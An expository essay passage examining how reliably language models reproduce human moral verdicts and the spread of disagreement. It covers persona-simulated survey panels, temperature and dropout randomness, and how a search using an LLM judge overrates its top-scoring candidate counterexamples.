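For a single dilemma, 32 judgments are too few to apply a three-quarters standard reliably. If 24 of 32 people condemn an act, the observed share is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 87%. The dataset is better for measuring a judge's average performance than for deciding whether a particular case is a counterexample.

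The people are also Reddit users who chose to comment on an English-language forum. Russo and colleagues caution that their judgments probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. The gap might be larger for a population less represented in the models' training text.

Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to remove the forum's style. The team did this partly because models reading the original posts tended to side with the narrator even when over 90% of commenters condemned the narrator. After rewriting, models matched people about equally well whether the commenters supported or condemned the narrator. In a check with 100 people, those who read the new versions gave the same answers about the main facts in 86% to 92% of cases. The check did not cover tone, which could affect a verdict without changing any facts.

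In the 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues reported the same gaps and added that the models' usual verdict on the most divisive dilemmas was "acceptable". The published version omits this detail. In the preprint, 63% of the forum's comments excused the narrator and 27% condemned them, but the published version reverses these figures. It is therefore unclear whether the models' usual verdict matched the majority of comments.

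The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds, such as autonomy, honesty and tradition. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. The two lists shared nine values, so the models mostly left out less common ones. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference may come from style, because the models wrote to a fixed format and people wrote freely.

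### Near-perfect correlation with different ratings

A model's ratings can also differ from people's average ratings even when the two are highly correlated. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues. They compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Wu and Dreher describe the correlation as almost perfect, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations.

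The models tended to rate good and neutral actions higher than people did, and bad actions lower. This exaggeration barely affects the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If people's average ratings of three acts were −2, −1 and 1, and a model's were −4, −2 and 2, the correlation would be 1. But people's average of −1 could come from an even split, while the model's −2 for the same act looks more like general disapproval. A researcher who treated strong ratings as a sign of agreement would therefore overestimate how many people share the verdict.

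Across the 60 situations, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an average over many people can fall anywhere between the points of a scale, while a single answer is usually a round number. Still, identical scores are a practical problem for a search that picks the candidate case with the clearest conflict between judge and principle. If people reject the principle's verdict almost unanimously in one case and only narrowly in another, and the judge gives both the same score, the search has no basis for choosing the first.

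### The same verdict on different grounds

Even when a model's verdict matches the majority's, its reasons may differ from theirs. The reasons matter to a search because the program has to rewrite the principle after each counterexample, and the verdict alone doesn't determine how to rewrite it.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for verdicts and reasons on 500 short items from an existing benchmark. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items.

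In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across all the items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

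Suppose a search is testing the principle that any true excuse cancels a duty, and the stolen car is the winning case. Everyone agrees on the verdict in that case, but the people and the models give different reasons for it. If the program uses the people's reason, it might add that the excuse must bear on the duty. If it uses the models' reason, it might add that the excuse must not involve wrongdoing. Now suppose someone refuses to pay the toll because they are wearing a blue hat. The first revision correctly rules out this excuse. The second is a worse principle because it allows the excuse, since wearing a blue hat involves no wrongdoing.

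For items about ordinary right and wrong, people and models could select several principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections *A* and *B* as

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of principles in both selections divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.35 between people and models. On its own this looks low, but two people overlapped by only 0.42 on average. Most of the difference between people and models on these items is therefore no greater than the difference between one person and another. The leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69, even though they came from three companies. A panel of these models would show less variety of moral reasoning than a panel of people.

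The agreement figures also conceal some division among the people. Each item allowed two verdicts, so if three people judged it, they either agreed or split two to one. Two randomly chosen people agree on all items of the first kind and a third of the second. They agreed on 88.1% of items overall, so if *u* is the share of unanimous items,

*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.881,

which gives *u* = 0.82. On about 18% of items, then, the "majority verdict" was that of two people out of three. All five people had a broadly Central European background, so a wider pool might have disagreed more. The reasons are also only those that the models stated. A model may state a reason that played no part in producing its verdict.

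Wu and Dreher found a similar contrast in judgments of whistleblowers. In their scenario, one doctor finds out that another has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People in an earlier study had rated the first doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6. Five models rated the same scenario, with 200 simulated respondents for each version. The table, which uses a sample of 125 people, shows how much the average rating rose when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

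| Rater | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, mostly for doing their duty. They did not see the doctor as more eager to help others, and they were more likely to suspect hostility. Every model rated the doctor as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and most showed little or no increase in suspected hostility. The 95% confidence interval for the change in people's helpfulness ratings is −0.50 to +0.48, so even the models' smallest increase falls outside it.

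The models' average ratings of the doctor's character across the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, but each correlation is based on only four data points. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to a newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). Wu and Dreher did not register their analyses in advance. They also tested only one scenario, so other moral cases could give different results.

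The scenario doesn't state why the doctor reports the fraud, so readers have to supply a motive. For a reader who suspects hostility but still approves of the report, the case counts against the principle that it is wrong to report a colleague out of a wish to harm them. That principle doesn't apply if a judge rates the doctor as purely helpful. The simulated respondents gave little sign that readers might differ on this point. Changing their age, gender and student status had little effect, and in two versions of the scenario, every respondent simulated with Gemini gave the same average rating for duty. The generator could avoid the problem by stating the motive.

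### Whether added randomness represents disagreement

If models' answers are too uniform, a simple response is to make them more random. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) did this to 32 open models in *Dropouts in Confidence*, using a technique called dropout. While a model was answering, they randomly set to zero 5% or 10% of the numerical weights that determine how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of other parts.

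They used dilemmas like the Moral Machine's and measured how far each model's preferences were from people's on that experiment's nine features. At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one did not change. The best result was for Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The improvements were broadly similar when they changed the labels on the answer options.

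Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models improved because they became less overconfident. Their own measure of uncertainty gives only partial support for this. For a dilemma in which the model chooses the first option with probability *p*, its uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each option half the time. The total uncertainty across a set of dilemmas has two parts:

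H(average of *p*) = average of H(*p*) + *I*.

The first part is the model's average uncertainty about a single dilemma. The second, *I*, measures how much its answers depend on which dilemma it reads.

Suppose a model chooses the first option with probability 0.9 in each of two dilemmas. The average of *p* is 0.9, so the total uncertainty is 0.47. The average uncertainty about each dilemma is also 0.47, so *I* is 0. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the average of *p* becomes 0.5 and the total rises to 1. The model is still as certain about each dilemma as before, so the whole increase is in *I*.

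Dropout had this kind of effect. The total and *I* both rose, while the average uncertainty about each dilemma hardly changed. The models' answers therefore depended more on the dilemma but, on average, were no more divided on each one. That change could bring their preferences closer to people's without representing any disagreement.

The distance also reflects average preferences rather than the share of people who give each verdict on a particular case. If 75% of decisions spare the young, people may be divided three to one on every dilemma, or they may all choose the young on three quarters of the dilemmas and the old on the rest. A model could match the average in either situation and still be wrong about every case. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout does not guarantee better alignment, and that models should ideally learn uncertainty from data that reflect cultural norms.

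The same question applies to Russo and colleagues' temperature results. Every model they tested had a smaller gap at a temperature of 1 than at 0. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.34 to 0.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.41 to 0.29. But randomness can reduce the gap without adding any information about who disagrees. A judge that gives the majority verdict 75% of the time on every dilemma would have a gap of |0.75 − *c*|, which averages about 0.125 on a set like theirs. That is half the gap of a judge that always gives the majority verdict. It is also smaller than the gap of any method in the first table, but not smaller than that of the remedy Russo and colleagues propose.

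This imaginary judge could not identify split cases, because it would give the same 75% for an act that 51% of people condemn and for one that 99% condemn. Under a three-quarters standard, small random differences in its answers would determine which cases counted as counterexamples.

People's verdicts on different cases are also correlated, while independent random answers are not. Suppose half of a population condemns both the family that eats its dog and the man who has sex with a chicken, and the other half condemns neither. A model that answered "wrong" half the time in each case, independently, would match both shares exactly. But if each pair of its answers stood for one person, half of these simulated people would condemn one act and excuse the other, which nobody in the population does. A program that rewrote the principle to suit them would be searching for a distinction between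 the two acts that no one draws.

A judge's uncertainty would represent disagreement better if it were higher on the cases that divide people. In Kwon and colleagues' original models, without dropout, it mostly was not. People strongly preferred to save more lives but were almost evenly divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, yet most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models were usually less confident.

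## Why asking a model to answer as a member of a group is unreliable

Persona prompting is an attempt to show who disagrees with whom, which random answers cannot do. A researcher tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 60-year-old Catholic woman from Recife, puts the same question to many such personas, and counts the answers. The method predicted American votes well in early tests. Later studies of social and moral attitudes found that simulated members of a group are too similar, and that models often get the differences between groups wrong.

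### From a description to a simulated population

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known early case for the method. The team wrote short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American surveys and gave them to GPT-3. One began "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and went on to state the person's race and sex. To predict votes, the team added an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that the model would continue with each candidate's name.

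*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets out what has become the standard procedure. The researcher prompts the model with a set of personas, treats each answer as one draw from the answers that people of that description would give, and adds the answers up. Write *b* for a description, P(*b*) for the share of the population it fits, and P("wrong" | *b*) for the model's probability of answering "wrong" when given that description. The simulated verdict share is

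*ŝ* = Σ P(*b*) · P("wrong" | *b*),

summed over all descriptions. A representative survey supplies P(*b*), so the simulated population has the right mix of ages and races even if the training text does not. But P("wrong" | *b*) comes from the model alone. Suppose 30% of a population is young and 70% is old, and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The simulated share is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62%. If only half of the old people would really answer "wrong", the true share is 41%, and getting the mix of ages right does nothing to correct the error.

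GPT-3 predicted survey participants' votes in American elections well. It put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the survey. It put Donald Trump's share at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% in the survey, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The model's choice matched the individual participant's in 85% to 89% of cases. In another test, the model listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Readers thought a person had written 61.2% of the model's lists, and 61.7% of the lists that people had actually written.

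However, the descriptions stated which party each person identified with, so a rule that everyone votes for their own party would also have done well. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but for independents who leaned towards neither party it was only 53% in 2020, close to chance. A typical persona includes nothing that indicates a person's verdict on a family that eats its dog as directly as party indicates a vote. Argyle and colleagues wrote that researchers have to test a model on each subject and group before relying on it.

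### What outsiders write about a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that the usual way of training models makes them poor at answering as members of a group. Their argument has two parts, and in the first they explain why a model would misportray a group.

1. When a prompt names a group, the model draws on text that mentions the group by name.
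2. Writers seldom state their own identity, so outsiders may have written as much of this text as members did.
3. A model that speaks as a member will therefore often repeat what outsiders think of members.

The second part explains why the model would flatten the group, making its members sound alike.

1. Training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text.
2. Its answers will therefore cluster around what a typical member might say, however often a researcher repeats the question.

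The second part is weaker than the first. The usual training measure, cross-entropy, penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose 60% of a group's members would write "wrong" and 40% "not wrong". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*),

which is 0.67 when *q* = 0.6 and 1.23 when *q* = 0.95. This training therefore favours matching the split. Later training on raters' preferences, which can favour a single answer, is a likelier cause of flattening, and Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for the GPT models. The outsiders' text could be another cause. If outsiders write about a group as though its members were all alike, a model could reproduce that text perfectly and still miss the variety.

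To test both predictions, the team recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability. Some people answered for themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times as each identity. The team compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers using six measures. Four were based on the wording or meaning of the text, and two on the answers' positions on a five-point scale.

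The table gives the number of comparisons, across all models and measures, in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

| Persona | What life is like for the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

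On political questions, the models' answers also resembled those of outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and for people born after about 1997. Misportrayal was less consistent for the other identities. The comparisons aren't independent, because the six measures use the same answers. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suspect that models do worst with groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom refer to their own race.

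The team found no misportrayal on the questions that may be most relevant to a language-model judge. These asked people to say whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively, and identity made little difference to either the people's answers or the models'. Judging whether a message is offensive is closer to giving a moral verdict than describing one's life is. The evidence that models repeat outsiders' views is therefore stronger for essays than for one-word verdicts.

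Flattening was much more widespread. Wang and colleagues measured variety in four ways: how many unusual words and phrases the answers contained, how far apart the answers were in meaning, how widely those meanings were spread overall, and how many points of the five-point scale the answers covered. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. Across 100 answers, the GPT models tended to use only three of the five points. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

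Two remedies helped somewhat. Giving the persona a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling him a Black man, often moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, but it worked less well for white personas. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but at 1.4 the model wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### Changing the wording of the persona

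If a name works better than a label, other changes of wording might help too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined prompts from 47 earlier papers and found three common ways of introducing a persona. A prompt can assign the role ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person, or present the traits as answers in an interview. It can give the traits as a phrase, as a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or through a name such as Ms. Garcia. The team tested all nine combinations on five open models and 15 groups defined by race and gender.

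Both names and the interview format led to self-descriptions with fewer words that set a group apart, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-white ones. They also nearly eliminated cases in which models playing Hispanic people answered English prompts in another language.

The effect on opinions was smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the spread of simulated answers and the real spread in American surveys, where a perfect match would score 0 and random answers scored 0.25. For the best model, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the traits outright, and names made no difference. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. The Llama model was good at identifying the majority's view, but in 88% of cases it gave one option a probability above 99.9%.

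*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with and without personas, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and more than 2,300 American respondents. Each persona listed up to eight traits of a real respondent, including age, education, income and religion. With personas, the share of answers that matched the respondent's own fell from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 13B and rose from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant. Random answers would have matched 27.3% of the time.

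Accuracy also rose for some groups and fell for others. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups, such as the four farm owners, for whom Qwen's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 39.5%. A change among so few people is weak evidence about farm owners in general. Both models are small, and one is several years old, so the study can't show how today's best models would do. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples simulated with the newer GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

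### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Models can also exaggerate how much people's opinions depend on their group, even though flattening suggests that a simulated population would be too uniform. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an American survey and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for models. Chance would account for only a small part of these differences. With about 100 simulated answers per question and seven political groups, politics would appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if the answers were random.

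Flattening and exaggeration are compatible because variation has two parts. Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size, and write *s*₍g₎ for the share of group *g* that answers "wrong" and *s̄* for the average of these shares. Then

variation between groups = average of (*s*₍g₎ − *s̄*)²,

variation within groups = average of *s*₍g₎(1 − *s*₍g₎),

and the fraction that group membership explains is the first divided by the sum of the two. If 55% of one group and 45% of another condemn an act, the first part is 0.0025 and the second is 0.2475, so membership explains 1% of the variation. If a model gives 95% and 5% instead, the parts become 0.2025 and 0.0475, and membership explains 81%. The simulated members of each group now nearly all agree, and the groups seem to be opposites. The overall share is 50% in both cases, so a researcher who checked only the total would find a perfect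 match.

Models showed the same exaggeration when Suchecki and Florès gave them European profiles. A profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The models relied on a few traits, and often on the one closest in meaning to the question. When the team removed the most influential trait from the profile, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

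The traits a researcher chooses for the personas could therefore determine which groups disagree in a simulated public. In the dog story, the verdicts may split by religion if the personas state religion, or by social class if they state class instead.

### When extra detail makes personas more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding traits to personas can make them more alike, rather than turning stereotypes into individuals. They started with only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. For each persona, they recorded the numbers inside the model as it answered a fixed set of questions, and measured how far apart different personas were. For one large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 with two traits to 5.9 with five.

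The contraction in distance between the personas' internal states was about 59% in this model but only 35% in the version without the later training to follow instructions. That training seems to strengthen the effect, though it can't be the only cause. Prompt length doesn't explain the contraction, because describing the same traits at greater length did not consistently bring the personas closer together. Two personas with similar internal states could still give different verdicts.

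A second test, by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, used verdicts from the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars. They defined groups by up to four traits, such as country and religiosity, then measured how far apart each pair of groups actually was and how far apart a model placed them. Across pairs, the correlation between the two distances ranged from −0.30 (Llama 3.2 90B) to 0.09 for the six models tested.

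An invented example with three groups shows what such a correlation means. The percentages are the shares of each group that condemn an act.

| Group | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 35% |

| Pair | Real distance | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 points | 25 points |
| A and C | 70 points | 15 points |
| B and C | 50 points | 40 points |

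The correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.29. Groups A and C disagree most in reality but least in the simulation. By a three-quarters standard, the act is a counterexample for group A and a split case for group B, but in the simulation it is a split case for A and a counterexample for B.

A correlation of this kind ignores the size of the distances. If the simulated distances were 2, 7 and 5 points, the correlation would be 1, although the model had almost erased the disagreement. A low correlation can also make a model look worse than it is. The team chose these pairs because they disagreed strongly. If every real distance is between 60 and 70 points, a model could correctly place the groups in each pair far apart and still get the order of the pairs wrong. The results therefore show that these models ranked the strong disagreements poorly, but are weaker evidence that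 the models missed them altogether.

### What personas get right

Answers from personas do carry some information about how people will respond. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of people surveyed later. For three of the four kinds of group tested, the simulated answers predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction. They also predicted the ranking of 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, though they varied less between respondents than people's answers did. A researcher could use such results to choose which candidate cases to show people first.

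A few well-chosen traits can work better than many. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had personas predict whether marketing emails would get a high or low response. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles and 50% for a model without a persona. On moral questions, the best personas scored about 0.82 for agreement with people and the worst about 0.45, and adding more than a thousand words of detail barely changed either score. But the team could tell good combinations of traits from bad ones only by comparing them with human data, and the best combination varied between models and subjects.

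If the aim is only to get varied ideas, the personas need not represent anyone. Wang and colleagues found that personas defined by invented details, such as pets and favourite meals, produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas defined by race or gender. A search could use such personas to help its generator write more varied cases, as long as nobody treated them as a sample of the public.

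The most promising approach starts from real individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer spend about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on social issues and following up on their answers. The participants also completed surveys and experiments. In the updated version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received one person's information at a time and predicted that person's answers to 150 survey questions. The team withheld the answers to the questions it was testing so that the model couldn't copy them.

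| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, race and other demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Participant's own short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a very capable model, then, simulating people from their demographic traits was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. These simulations agreed more often with a model that knew nothing about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). Simulations based on interviews combined with survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%). Both of the errors described above were also smaller. The spread of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real spread, and the average correlation between attitudes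 and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, closer to the real value of 0.26.

Interviews did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games with real money. The interview-based simulations also overestimated the effects of five social science experiments by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic personas. A simulation that predicts 73% of individual answers correctly can still misestimate the share of people who give each verdict. If all its errors on a yes-or-no question went in the same direction, the simulated share would be wrong by 27 percentage points.

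The method also requires real people from the reference population. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. A participant could instead spend the two hours judging 120 moral cases at one minute each. Interviews make more sense when a search needs thousands of verdicts or has to continue without waiting for people to judge each new case. An interview can be much shorter, since removing 80% of the transcript only reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. But every interview was in English, and a researcher who needed verdicts from Recife would have to recruit people there and test the simulations again.

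### The dog story before a simulated panel

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the dog story refutes the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. The researcher has a model play several hundred residents of Philadelphia and Recife instead of interviewing real ones, and asks each simulated resident whether anyone should stop or punish the family.

The panel could show agreement where the real groups disagree. In Philadelphia, 80% of the low-status group would stop or punish the family, but only 10% of the students would. If the model's own verdict is lenient and the personas barely change it, perhaps 10% of each simulated group would do so. The panel would then suggest that most people in both groups accept the meal. Personas made similarly little difference when Wu and Dreher asked models about a whistleblower, and in Russo and colleagues' study, personas did no better than a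 plain question.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, found a similar uniformity on cases chosen because people disagreed about them. They gave four models 500 personas and 131 disputes from a Reddit forum. Each model rated who was to blame, from 1 for the author of the post to 5 for the others involved. People's average rating was 3 for every dispute. In three of the models, every group of personas averaged below 3, towards blaming the author, whatever its age, country, class or politics. Political ideology and personality affected only how much the personas blamed the author.

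These are averages, so the personas may still disagree about individual disputes, and GPT-4o's tilt without a persona was small, at 2.86. The direction of the tilt may also depend on how researchers present the posts, as it did in Russo and colleagues' study. But a researcher who saw young and old, rich and poor, and Chinese and Brazilian personas all lean the same way could easily conclude that these groups broadly agree, when the shared lean may only be one model's tendency.

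The panel could also show a false division between groups. In Recife, 57% of the low-status group and 40% of the students would stop or punish the family, so both groups are split. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that models made the gaps between groups two to four times their real size. If the panel quadrupled this 17-point gap around the same midpoint, the shares would be 82.5% and 14.5%. By a three-quarters standard, the story would look like a counterexample for the low-status group and an acceptable act to the students. With equal numbers in each group, the overall share would still be 48.5%, so comparing averages for the whole sample would not reveal the mistake.

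## How a search turns the judge's errors into false counterexamples

If a simulated panel misjudges the dog story, the researcher gets one wrong answer. A search program has its judge assess thousands of candidate cases and keeps those where the judge most firmly rejects the principle's verdict. This makes it more likely to keep cases where the judge is wrong to reject that verdict. A judge can therefore be right about most cases but wrong about most of the counterexamples it accepts. When the judge wrongly agrees with the principle's verdict, the program discards a real counterexample, which never appears in the results.

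### Why the highest-scoring case is overrated

For a candidate case *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the share of the reference population that rejects the principle's verdict, and let *m*(*x*) be the judge's score for that share, from 0 to 1. If the required share is 0.8, the case is a counterexample when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.8, but the program can use only *m*(*x*). It reports a false counterexample when *m*(*x*) ≥ 0.8 and *h*(*x*) < 0.8, and misses a real one when *m*(*x*) < 0.8 and *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.8.

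Suppose 60% of people reject the principle's verdict in each of four cases, and the judge scores the cases 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The scores average 0.60, so the judge is right on average. But the program takes the case with the highest score, records it as a counterexample and repairs the principle, even though people are equally split on all four cases.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *x*\* for the case with the highest score and *x*′ for the case that most people really reject. Then

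*m*(*x*\*) − *h*(*x*\*) ≥ *m*(*x*\*) − *h*(*x*′) ≥ *m*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*′).

The first step holds because no case has a higher *h* than *x*′, and the second holds because no case has a higher *m* than *x*\*. If the judge's errors average zero on every case, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's score is on average at least as high as it should be.

The overrating grows with the number of cases searched. If *h* is the same for every case and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three cases, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.24 with 1,000. For split cases with *h* = 0.6 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winning score would average about 0.75 with ten cases and 0.92 with 1,000.

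Smith and Winkler also found that the effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then usually wins on merit. This matters for the judges in question, whose reputation rests on lists of very different acts. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula that takes these differences into account. Write *V* for the variance of the judge's errors, λ for the fraction of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between cases, and *c*ₙ for the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner is overrated by

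√(*V*(1 − λ)) · *c*ₙ.

The table applies this to one invented judge and the best of 100 cases, for which *c*ₙ is about 2.51.

| | Broad list of acts | Doubtful cases from a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of *h* | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| λ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between *m* and *h* | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Overrating of the winner | 0.08 | 0.18 |

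On the broad list, the judge has the same correlation that GPT-3.5 reached in 2023. Its errors are no larger on the doubtful cases, but they account for half of the variance in its scores there, and it overrates the winner of the search by 18 percentage points.

A judge that gives many cases the same score can also fail at this task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them, a program that takes the top score picks among them at random, even if the judge does well on the whole dataset. If these numbers were shares of people, only the first would reach 0.8, and three picks in four would be false counterexamples.

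Asking the judge about the winner again helps little, because repeated answers share most of their errors. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge can give almost perfectly repeatable answers and still strongly favour the response in a particular position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

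Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using programs that resemble a search for counterexamples. A model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and the program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with a 16-question test and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 questions. These errors came from chance, so a larger test reduced them, but it would not reduce errors from a judge's consistent misreadings.

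### Few counterexamples among many split cases

The judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the cases it accepts are real counterexamples if real ones are rare. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate cases for a principle. Fifty are real counterexamples, people disagree about 250, and most people support the principle's verdict in the other 700. The judge accepts 95% of the real counterexamples, 60% of the split cases and 2% of the rest. The rate for split cases is high because models tend to give a firm verdict even where people disagree.

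| Kind of case | Number | Share the judge accepts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real counterexample | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Split | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Supports the principle | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 211.5 |

Only 47.5 of the 211.5 accepted cases, or about 22%, are real counterexamples. Yet the judge is right about 83% of all the cases and 98% of those that aren't split, so a researcher who tested it on clear cases would think it excellent.

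The program now repairs the principle several times, and the generator writes another 1,000 cases. The repairs have dealt with most of the real problems, so only 10 cases are real counterexamples, while 250 are split and 740 support the principle. On average, the judge accepts 9.5 of the real counterexamples, 150 of the split cases and 14.8 of the supporting cases, so only about 5% of its acceptances are right. Its overall accuracy is still 83%, so the researcher could not tell from that figure that the search should have stopped.

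Repairs can use up real counterexamples but not split cases, which stay split whichever verdict the revised principle gives.

A judge used in a search needs above all to recognise when people disagree about a case. With the invented numbers, if it accepted 30% of these split cases instead of 60%, the share of correct acceptances in the first round would rise from 22% to 35%. If it instead never accepted a case that supports the principle, the share would rise only to 24%.

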